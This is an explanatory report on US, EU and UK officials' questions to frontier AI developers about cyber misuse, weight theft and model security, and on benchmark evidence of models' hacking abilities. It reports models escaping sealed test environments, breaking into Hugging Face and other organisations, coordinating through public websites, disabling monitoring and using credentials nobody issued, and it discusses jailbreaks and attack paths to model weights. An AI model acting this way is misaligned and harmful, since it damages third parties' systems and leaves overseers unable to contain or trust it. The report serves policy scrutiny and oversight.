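# What policymakers ask AI developers about cyber misuse and model security, and how far the answers hold

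## What are officials worried about, and what power do they have to get answers?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models and are known in the field as frontier developers. Their models can write software, find flaws in it and carry out long tasks with little supervision, abilities that are as useful for breaking into computer systems as for defending them. Since late 2025, legislators and regulators, mostly American but also European, have asked these companies how they keep hackers from using the models and spies and criminals from stealing them. In the summer of 2026, they also began asking how the companies keep their own models from breaking into other people's systems. Whether a developer has to answer depends on who is asking, since a letter from a few members of Congress does not oblige it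 to respond, but a formal request from the European Commission can lead to a heavy fine.

### Models, weights and the machines around them

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants, and the finished weights hold most of what the developer paid for in training. In a study of how to protect weights, the policy research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. By comparison, RAND estimated that running a copy costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of the calculation), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights.

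Most customers never get access to the weights. They type into an app, or their own software sends requests to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API), and only the model's reply comes back. The developer's staff can therefore inspect the traffic, block a request or close an account. But the model has to stay online to earn money, which limits how far the company can cut it off from the internet.

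Customers increasingly want agents, which are models given software tools and a goal. An agent repeatedly runs a command, reads the result and picks the next step. It can carry out the steps of a hack itself, while a chatbot's advice has no effect until a person acts on it.

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and most of the controls just described don't apply to these open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, explains that nobody can recall such a model. Hosting sites can delete their copies, but other copies remain on private disks and people upload them again elsewhere. The developer can publish a fix for a flaw, but users don't have to install it. Users run the model on their own machines, so the developer can't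 see their requests. They can also retrain it on harmful examples until it stops refusing, or delete the code that filters its outputs. The same openness lets outside researchers study a model and lets users keep sensitive data on their own machines, so policymakers have real benefits to weigh against these risks. The report puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that lag holds, the safeguards around any closed model will help only for a limited time before a comparable model is available without them.

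Officials often ask about "model infrastructure" as if it were one thing. It includes:

- the training clusters, where thousands of specialised chips produce the weights;
- the storage that holds the finished weights and their backups;
- the servers that run the model and answer customers;
- the accounts through which staff reach all of these;
- the test environments, closed-off systems in which the developer tries out what a model can do;
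- the outside contractors who supply equipment, code or testing;
- the cloud hosts that own many of the data centres.

RAND counted 38 ways an attacker might reach a model's weights, grouped into nine families. They range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, wiretaps and tampered equipment. One of the cheaper tools is a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer.

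### Misuse, theft and breaches by the developer's own model

Legislators most readily raise the danger of misuse, in which a customer with an ordinary account uses the model to attack someone else. The target may have data stolen, pay a ransom or lose services. Representative Shri Thanedar expressed a typical version of this worry at a joint hearing on 17 December 2025, transcribed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and added that advanced AI makes attacks easier for poorer countries and organised criminals. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, cited in a written answer a campaign backed by the Chinese Communist Party as proof that attackers were already probing frontier models for use in attacks.

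Theft is a different problem, because whoever copies the weights can run the model with no refusals, no monitoring and no account for anyone to close. The developer loses its investment, and the public faces roughly the risks of an open-weight release, except that the model may be the strongest in existence and nobody decided to release it. Bengio and colleagues reported no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND, writing earlier, counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. The two statements are consistent only if a leak does not count as a theft. The lack of confirmed cases is also weak evidence of safety, because the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

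The newest danger is that a model may cause a breach itself, without a hostile outsider. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had broken out of a sealed environment during a security evaluation. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, reports this alongside similar disclosures from Anthropic. The victim of such a breach may be an organisation that has never done business with the developer, and the developer has no suspicious customer to ban or thief to catch.

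A safeguard against one of these dangers can be worthless against another. A classifier, for example, is a second and usually smaller model that screens requests for signs of misuse. It runs on the developer's servers, between the customer and the main model, so a thief who copies the weights can run the main model without it. Strong encryption and tight limits on who may open the weight files make theft harder, but they don't stop a criminal with a paid account, who doesn't need the files. Neither measure helps when the developer's own staff have told a model to attack a practice target and someone has left a route open to the internet. That case requires a network that is actually closed, and a person or program that watches the run and can stop it. RAND makes the same point about theft alone, that strong security against one category of attack leaves the others open. A company that responds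 to a question about stolen weights by describing its usage policy has therefore not answered the question.

### Who the attackers are

Anyone who claims that a safeguard works needs to specify which attackers it works against. RAND classifies attackers by what they can put into a single operation. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same scale. The figures are upper bounds, which RAND intends as rough thresholds along a continuum.

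| Attacker | People | Time | Budget for one operation | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled criminals and hobbyists | 1, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| Lone professional hackers | 1, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Own tools, no access |
| Organised criminal groups | 10 experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access |
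| Insiders | Often 1 | Varies | Far less than a criminal group | Legitimate access to sensitive systems |
| State services, standard operation | 100, across several professions | A year | $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| State services, top priority | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Access and infrastructure built up over decades |

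RAND puts insiders in the same class as criminal groups because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. Insiders still warrant their own row, since the measures overlap only in part. For example, background checks don't stop a ransomware gang in another country, and a firewall doesn't stop a senior researcher who already has the login.

The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations a year at the $10 million level. Some of their budgets are public or have leaked. RAND cites at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations at the US Department of Defense in 2020, and allegations that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year. States also reuse their tools, so the cost of developing an attack from scratch overstates what they spend to attack one more company.

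The scale measures expertise by headcount and money, but as Thanedar's remark hints, a capable model supplies some expertise to people who have neither staff nor money. An amateur with a good agent may belong a row or two further down the table than his budget alone would place him.

### Letters, briefings, hearings and subpoenas

In the US Congress, the power to compel answers belongs to committees, not to individual members or even a committee's ranking member, who is its senior member from the minority party. *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024), a short guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, states that such members cannot open an official investigation or issue a subpoena, though they may seek voluntary cooperation from private persons. A company can therefore ignore most letters from individual members without penalty, though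 it risks bad publicity, and a member it ignored may remember this if they later chair a committee. The Justice Department's view is that even federal agencies may choose whether to answer such requests.

In August 2026 House Democrats sent OpenAI a letter with 23 questions and a two-week deadline, and called for AI chief executives to testify under oath. As the minority party, they could not compel that testimony themselves. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make it happen, but under House rules a Republican committee chair could also have issued a subpoena.

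A letter from a committee chair is also voluntary on its face, but the committee can follow it with a subpoena. Committees get most of their information through letters, calls between staff and requests for documents, and the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) notes that many companies and agencies comply in part or in full. The manual also quotes the Supreme Court's warning that volunteered information "is not always accurate or complete".

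Lying to a committee is legally much riskier than staying silent. A wilfully false statement in a committee's investigation is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even when the speaker is not under oath. Corruptly concealing documents from a committee's inquiry is a separate offence. The false-statement provision refers to investigations under the authority of a committee or another office of Congress, so on a plain reading it may not cover a reply to a single member's letter. Neither offence covers a true answer that gives very little information. The safe course for a company's lawyers is therefore to answer a committee accurately but in general terms, and many of the answers on record seem to follow it.

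In a closed briefing, company staff talk privately to members or their aides. A developer can discuss weaknesses it would not want an attacker to read about, but outsiders cannot check what the company said. Speakers are usually not under oath, though the law on false statements appears to cover interviews with committee staff. A committee that wants both privacy and an oath can take a deposition, which is a formal recorded interview. In the 2025–26 Congress, the House gave that power to every standing committee except Rules.

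A hearing puts the exchange on the public record, often under oath, but leaves little time to press a technical point. House members are guaranteed up to five minutes with each witness. The December 2025 hearing covered AI, quantum computing and cloud services in just over two and a half hours, with four witnesses, of whom only Graham and Google's Royal Hansen came from frontier developers. Members can follow up with written questions for the record, and the committee prints the answers with the transcript. These questions have no more force than the letter that delivers them. One witness's reply refers to a committee letter dated eight weeks after the December hearing. Representative James Walkinshaw had asked Graham how AI security would carry over to quantum computing, and Graham replied with three recommendations for Congress: more government testing of models, more sharing of threat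 intelligence, and export controls on advanced chips. Walkinshaw did not ask how Anthropic protects its own models, and the reply does not describe it.

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Nearly every House committee chair can issue one alone, while in the Senate almost every chair needs the ranking member's consent. The recipient generally cannot ask a court to block it in advance. A company that objects has to refuse, wait for Congress to act, and raise its objections then. Congress has two practical ways to enforce the order:

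- *Criminal contempt.* The full House or Senate normally votes to refer the refusal to federal prosecutors. The offence carries up to a year in prison, but the executive branch claims the right to decide whether to prosecute, and a conviction does not necessarily produce the documents.
- *A civil lawsuit.* A court can order the recipient to comply, so this route can actually get the information. The Senate has a statute that provides for such suits. The House has none, and its authority to sue is still open to dispute.

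### A regulator's request

European officials have stronger powers. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require documents and information from any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. According to the Commission's *Article 91* page, the request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted and the deadline. The Commission may also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access through an API or to the source code, according to a 2026 Commission implementing regulation.

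The EU has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600 million. A company can be fined just for refusing a request, wherever it has its headquarters, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. No congressional committee can threaten a similar penalty on its own authority.

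The Commission has started with security. Nemko Digital, a certification company, says the Commission has asked AI developers for information, and stresses that these requests are not findings against anyone. How much the Commission can do with the replies depends partly on staffing. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reports that 40 of the 140 staff at the Commission's AI Office work on AI safety. They have to judge answers from companies that know far more about their own systems than any regulator does.

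## Which questions do officials ask most often?

Four of the numbered lists of questions that members of Congress sent to developers in 2026 contain 56 questions in total. All four lists include a question about whom the company tells when something goes wrong, and three include one about what other incidents there have been. None of the 56 questions is about how a company spots a hacker among its paying customers, which is strange, because the current run of inquiries began in November 2025 over that worry.

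### How the emphasis moved

Politicians were asking about AI security well before then. In April 2023 Senator Mark Warner wrote to the heads of several AI companies, urging them to put security first and asking how they protected their models and training data. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House to have both their own staff and outsiders test models before release, and to invest in protecting unreleased weights from hackers and insiders. A year later five senators wrote to OpenAI, mostly about its safety research and treatment of employees, but they also asked how it would stop foreign adversaries from stealing a model.

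The current run of questions began in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. On 26 November Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, and two of his subcommittee chairmen invited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. The invitation contained no numbered questions (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025). The chairmen wrote that the attackers had succeeded despite strong safeguards and a quick response, and they treated Anthropic more as a witness to the threat than as a possible cause of it. Google and the encryption company Quantum Xchange also received invitations, according to the committee's announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025).

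Andy Ogles, one of the two subcommittee chairmen, opened the hearing on 17 December. According to the transcript from the House Committee on Homeland Security, he warned that AI makes attacks harder to detect and trace, and described China's use of automated tools to scan networks and manage stolen passwords. In that statement, he listed duties for government agencies and Congress but none for the developers.

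By spring 2026, officials worried mainly about theft. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model could quickly find and exploit serious software flaws. The same month, the White House accused China of copying American models on an "industrial scale" through distillation, which means training a new model on another model's outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave House committee staff a classified briefing on 23 April that touched on both matters, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

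On 29 April, Senators Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, and Jim Banks sent nine companies the same nine questions about Chinese espionage. Five of the questions are about staff and their access. Banks's office published the standard text in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). It gives a deadline of 26 May, which is probably more reliable than the 20 May date in Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*.

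In May, Anthropic gave the House Homeland Security Committee a live demonstration of Mythos. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* reports that the session covered safeguards in general terms, but the specific questions it describes were about who could use the model. Members asked whether Anthropic's legal dispute with the Defense Department was hindering access at other agencies, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian federal networks. They also discussed what such tools mean for water systems and other poorly funded services. Hendrix (2026), in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, records that Ogles's cybersecurity subcommittee held another hearing on 4 June, with industry witnesses including Google and the Frontier Model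 Forum, an association of large developers.

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July shifted officials' questions to the companies themselves. The models that escaped had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 31 July Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the senior Democrat on his subcommittee, asked OpenAI for a briefing in a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). They questioned how rigorously OpenAI secures and monitors its test environments, and why it had apparently failed to catch the models in real time. They also pointed out that guardrails meant to stop attackers can stop defenders from using a model to investigate a breach, a problem that hardly anyone else mentions.

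Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui sent much longer lists on 10 August. Their letter to OpenAI has 23 questions, with 33 lettered parts, and 29 signatures (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026). Their letter to Anthropic has 17 questions and 22 signatures (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026). It concerns three occasions on which Claude models reached the internet from tests at an outside evaluation firm, Irregular, and broke into real organisations. Both letters also demanded the logs and set a deadline of 24 August. Both companies replied, but neither met the standard of transparency the members had asked for, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Casar (2026) then sent OpenAI a list of nine points it had left unanswered, with answers due on 15 September.

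Two senators followed in the second week of September. After reports that OpenAI's agents had also taken over public websites to coordinate with one another, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sent the company seven questions (Office of Sen. Blumenthal, 2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee, opened an investigation. He sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions and requested a wide range of documents by 1 October, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Hawley wanted internal communications and the reasoning behind the leadership's decisions, and he also asked, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* dates his letter to 8 September, while the Deccan Chronicle dates it to 9 September.

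He took up liability again on 30 September, at a hearing on "rogue AI". Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify, Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The witnesses Liu quotes are AI safety researchers, a law professor and an executive from an industrial security firm, so the senators put their questions about OpenAI to outsiders.

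| Date | Sender | Recipient | Questions | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2025 | House Homeland Security chairmen | Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange | None numbered (invitation to testify) | Chinese state hackers' use of Claude |
| 17 December 2025 | Two House Homeland Security subcommittees | Anthropic, Google and two other witnesses | Oral, with written follow-up | AI, quantum computing and cloud services in cyberattacks |
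| 29 April 2026 | Grassley and Banks | Nine AI companies | 9 | Chinese espionage and insiders |
| 31 July 2026 | Ogles and Ramirez | OpenAI | None numbered (request for a briefing) | Escape from a test environment |
| 10 August 2026 | Casar, Matsui and 27 others | OpenAI | 23 | The Hugging Face breach |
| 10 August 2026 | Casar, Matsui and 20 others | Anthropic | 17 | Three breaches during outside tests |
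| 2 September 2026 | Casar | OpenAI | 9 points repeated from August | Gaps in OpenAI's reply |
| 8 or 9 September 2026 | Hawley | OpenAI | 16, plus documents | Leadership decisions and liability |
| 9 September 2026 | Blumenthal | OpenAI | 7 | Undisclosed incidents and limits on auditors |
| 30 September 2026 | Hawley's subcommittee | Outside experts | Oral | Attacks by AI agents |

Most of these changes in subject followed something a company chose to publish: Anthropic's report on the Chinese campaign, its announcement of Mythos, and then the two companies' accounts of their own breaches. Officials have mostly asked about the latest incident and left earlier subjects unsettled. The letters in the table from July onwards contain almost nothing about stolen weights, although nobody had shown that the weights were safe.

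By December the White House was also setting requirements. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They also note that Democrats take control of Congress in January. Some of the members who could only write letters in August may then chair committees, and could ask the same questions again with the power to issue subpoenas.

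### The questions that recur

Grassley and Banks asked each company for its policy on telling the US government if it suspects that a foreign-linked actor has copied its weights, and asked any company without a policy to explain why. They also asked about a model that tries to copy out weights by itself or otherwise acts against its operator's intent. They asked this in April, almost three months before OpenAI's disclosure. Casar and Matsui also asked about notice to affected parties, law enforcement and other developers. Blumenthal asked when the safety committee of OpenAI's board found out.

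Questions about detection are nearly as common, but since July they have been about the company's own models. Casar and Matsui asked whether OpenAI found the breach before or after Hugging Face did. Blumenthal asked how OpenAI had missed nearly 20,000 messages that its agents posted on public websites over several weeks. Casar and Matsui also asked how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised limits, for example by disabling monitoring or using passwords nobody had issued to it. At the September hearing Senator Andy Kim worried that policymakers don't know the full scale of such incidents because companies may never report many of them.

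To learn what the models can do, members mostly ask what the models have already done. Casar and Matsui asked both companies how many previously unknown software flaws their models had found during the incidents and related tests, and whether the software's maintainers had been told. This is a good approach because maintainers can check a count of flaws and the date of each fix, whereas a company could answer a broader question with a general description of its model's abilities.

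Only Grassley and Banks asked who can access the weights. They asked how many people had "direct or indirect privileged access", how that number had changed over time and, more contentiously, how many of those people were Chinese nationals. They were also the only ones to ask directly whether a company can stop a state from stealing its model. They asked each company whether it believed it could "robustly secure" its weights against Chinese attackers and, if not, what it would need. Asking what a company would need makes it easier to answer no, but a chief executive may still hesitate to say so in a letter that could become public, since the answer would also interest Chinese intelligence.

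Officials did not commonly ask who outside a company could check its answers until after the breaches. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had restricted what METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups that investigated the Hugging Face breach, could see. Casar and Matsui asked whether Anthropic had verified Irregular's test environment and why Irregular had not noticed the break-ins. They also challenged Anthropic's explanation that its models had wrongly believed the internet access was simulated. The published evidence for this appeared to be the models' own written reasoning, and the members pointed out that Anthropic's research had found such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. They asked whether the company had tested the explanation in other ways, such as rerunning the tests under changed conditions. This is among the most technically demanding questions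 on record. A bipartisan group of four senators made a more general request for AI companies to disclose more about their models publicly, partly so that outside evaluators could assess the risks, according to the Office of Sen. Britt.

Finally, Grassley and Banks asked what help the companies wanted from the government. Companies also request help without being asked, as Graham did in his written reply after the December hearing.

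### Questions from outside Congress

Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to Altman on 3 August, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They told OpenAI to preserve eleven classes of records, from material on the breach itself to staff complaints about testing safeguards, but asked no questions. They warned that failing to preserve the records could bring court sanctions if a lawsuit followed. This demand may prove more useful than another list of questions, because a company can answer a question with a summary, and the underlying records let someone else check it. The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI stop evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it can show that it has them under control. Stopping them would make it harder to answer other officials' questions about what the models can do, since such evaluations are one of the main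 ways a developer finds out. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) went further and announced a subpoena.

In Britain, Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee, wrote to six AI and cloud companies in September 2025 about AI in banking and insurance. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, Hillier (2025) asked Amazon Web Services eight questions and Anthropic, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI twelve each. She asked about outages, biased decisions and the risk that AI-driven trading could unsettle markets, but not about hackers using the models or theft of the weights. She told every company that she would publish its reply, which is her committee's usual practice and one that more members of Congress could copy.

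Mythos also changed what officials asked about in Britain, but the questions about it went mainly to public bodies. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, suggested that Anthropic might have discovered how to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". Hillier's committee was by then criticising the finance ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies under the rules for critical suppliers to the financial system before the end of 2026. The Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre* (2026) shows that Hillier wrote to the Centre about frontier models in June. The Centre replied on 16 July. In a letter to Hillier, the Bank of England warned that Mythos was no longer the only model of its kind, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had shown a similar jump in hacking ability.

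Financial supervisors put their questions to banks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent summoned the heads of banks including Citigroup and Goldman Sachs in April, and British regulators planned their own meeting about Mythos, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. This makes sense because supervisors have authority over banks and usually none over developers. But banks can describe only their own defences, not how Anthropic decides who gets the model or monitors their use of it.

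The British officials best placed to know are at the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had access to the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Parliament has had some trouble learning what the institute knows. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that his committee had asked in July to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. He said the institute did not reply until September, and then offered a date when members would be away.

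American legislators also put some of their questions to the government. In May, House members asked the National Cyber Director for a plan to handle the many software flaws that AI systems were finding, according to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026). CyberScoop reports that in August a group of senators asked the administration which standards and legal powers it would use to restrict a frontier model. The European Commission sends its requests for information directly to developers, but it does not seem to have published the questions.

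### Useful questions that officials rarely ask

In the 56 questions, officials never ask how many customers a developer has banned for hacking or how long each was active before anyone noticed, though a developer could measure both. They also never ask how often a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into giving forbidden help, gets past the company's filters, or how often the filters block legitimate defenders. Ogles and Ramirez recognized that filters can block defenders but did not ask for a number.

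When the senators asked about theft, they named one country and wanted a yes or no answer. A more useful question would be which kind of attacker the company's defences can withstand, who tested them, and when. A company might reasonably claim to keep out a criminal gang with $1 million and still be unlikely to stop a top-priority state operation. Grassley and Banks also asked how many people can reach the weights, but nobody asked how many copies exist, or which ones cloud hosts and contractors hold.

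The questions don't address open-weight models. Grassley and Banks asked Meta the same questions about guarding its weights as they asked the other companies, although the public can download the weights of many Meta models. They could have asked what tests a model must pass before Meta publishes its weights, and what the company would do if someone found a dangerous ability afterwards.

Casar and Matsui ended both of their August letters by asking what the company still did not know about its own incident. No one else in the table seems to have asked this. The question deserves wider use because a company can't answer it by attaching its security policy.

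## How much can current models do for an attacker?

The strongest models of 2026 can take over a small, poorly defended company network without further human help once someone has given them initial access. Skilled hackers could already do this, but now people without those skills can attempt it if the model's safeguards don't stop them, and skilled teams can attempt it more often.

### Uplift depends on who is attacking

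Officials usually ask whether a model makes new attacks possible, while specialists ask about uplift, which is the difference between what the same attacker can do with and without the model. An attacker without the new model still has search engines, ready-made hacking tools and every older model, so even a very capable model adds little if a similarly capable one is already available. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of its September model, describes checking whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort needed for an attack, including for finding flaws, writing reliable exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in) and keeping an intrusion going.

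Novices stand to gain the most because they lack the skills. A criminal group of ten professionals has the skills but too little time, and a model lets it attack more victims at once. A top state service already employs specialists and keeps its own stock of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to anyone who could fix them. It mainly gains speed and labour, as the Chinese state-sponsored group did when it had Claude Code do most of the work in the 2025 spying campaign.

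The results in this section come from tests in which a model works alone on a task that experts set up. These tests don't measure uplift directly, which would require having people attack a practice target, half with the model and half without. They are a fair guide to what a novice gains, because a user needs little skill when the model can do the whole job. They probably understate what experts gain, since experts can steer the model away from dead ends. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to measure its full ability, so those scores show what the model would do for someone who stole or jailbroke it, rather than for an ordinary customer.

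### Puzzles with a planted flaw

The oldest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string of text. The UK's AISI uses a suite of 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of them, with up to 50 million tokens (chunks of text that are on average a little shorter than a word) per attempt.

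A high score here is almost no evidence of how a model would perform against a defended target. Each puzzle contains a flaw by design, exploiting it takes only one or two skills, and nobody is watching for intruders. Some scores are also too high because the model found the answer online. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart, found that OpenAI's older GPT-5 did this three times in one set of 40 puzzles.

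These puzzles are also becoming too easy to tell the best models apart. Stanford's 2026 AI Index warned that tests meant to last for years "are saturated in months", according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). OpenAI has retired its puzzle set for that reason. A low score is still useful, because a model that fails simple puzzles is unlikely to be able to carry out a real attack.

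### Flaws in real software

Harder tests use real products. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 publicly known and already fixed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a description of each flaw and the fix, and has to write a working exploit. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. In a joint test with AISI in July, CAISI (2026) found that the most capable models achieved this on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not achieve it on any.

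In September OpenAI reported a score of 100 percent for Astra, even at the lowest reasoning effort it tried. OpenAI combined the results of five attempts per flaw, so the figure isn't directly comparable with CAISI's average. The company also suspects that the model's memory inflated the score. In one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and got in through a different one that it recalled from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra again far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

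An exploit for a known flaw works only against people who haven't installed the fix. High scores on ExploitBench therefore mean more risk for organisations that update slowly, but they don't show that a model can break into an up-to-date system. Tests on unknown flaws matter more, because exploits for those flaws, called zero-days, can work against up-to-date systems.

OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, up to 64 helper agents, and a goal. The experts could supervise but not offer ideas. OpenAI reports that Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. On the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into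 full control.

The outside testing firm Irregular had more mixed results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. One flaw Astra found lets a stranger read and change data in a widely used cloud database without logging in. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular may define "fully hardened" more strictly than OpenAI defines "hardened". Outsiders can't easily check, since OpenAI is withholding product names while the makers fix the flaws.

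Anthropic's models are improving too. Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, matches or beats Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that its successor, Mythos 5.2, is even better at finding flaws.

Even with a perfect exploit, an attacker still has to get it to the victim, move through the network and avoid notice. Astra seems weakest at avoiding notice. In Irregular's single-skill challenges, it averaged 100 percent on finding and exploiting flaws but 52 percent on evasion.

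### Whole networks, from foothold to takeover

AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test a full attack. The network has about 20 machines, and taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The table combines results from AISI and CAISI, all with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Weights | Average progress, out of 32 steps | Complete takeovers |
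|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Closed | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Strongest US models as of July 2026 | Closed | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Open | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Due for open release | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Mythos Preview at first failed a second simulation, of an industrial site, but it got stuck on the site's ordinary office computers, not its industrial equipment. A newer version has since completed all of AISI's simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

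These results are the best available evidence that a model can carry out the successive steps of an attack, but the simulated networks are easier to attack than a well-run real one. The model starts inside the network, nobody is defending the network, setting off an alarm has no consequences, and the designers have made sure that a route to the end exists. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but says it cannot tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It plans to add active monitoring and incident response to future simulations.

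Cost is not much of a barrier. An attempt with Opus 4.6 cost about £65, according to *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, an online reference page. At that price, even RAND's amateur with $1,000 could afford more than ten attempts. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit, so wealthier attackers who pay for more tokens can do better than the scores suggest.

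### How fast the models are improving

AISI also tracks a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The time horizon would grow nearly threefold in a year at the earlier rate and about sixfold at the later one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, but AISI could not say whether this was a one-off jump or a new rate of progress.

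Open-weight models trail the best closed models by less than they used to. AISI estimates that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is four to seven months behind them at hacking, while open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind. Kimi K3 fits this pattern, since in July it slightly outperformed Opus 4.6's results from February. CAISI also reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop any of the attack attempts.

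### From scores to a declared risk level

Developers use these results to decide how much protection a model needs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for hacking. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyber operations on a larger scale. It is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- it can find zero-days of every severity and write working exploits for them, in many hardened and critical real-world systems, without human help;
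- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when someone gives it only a broad goal.

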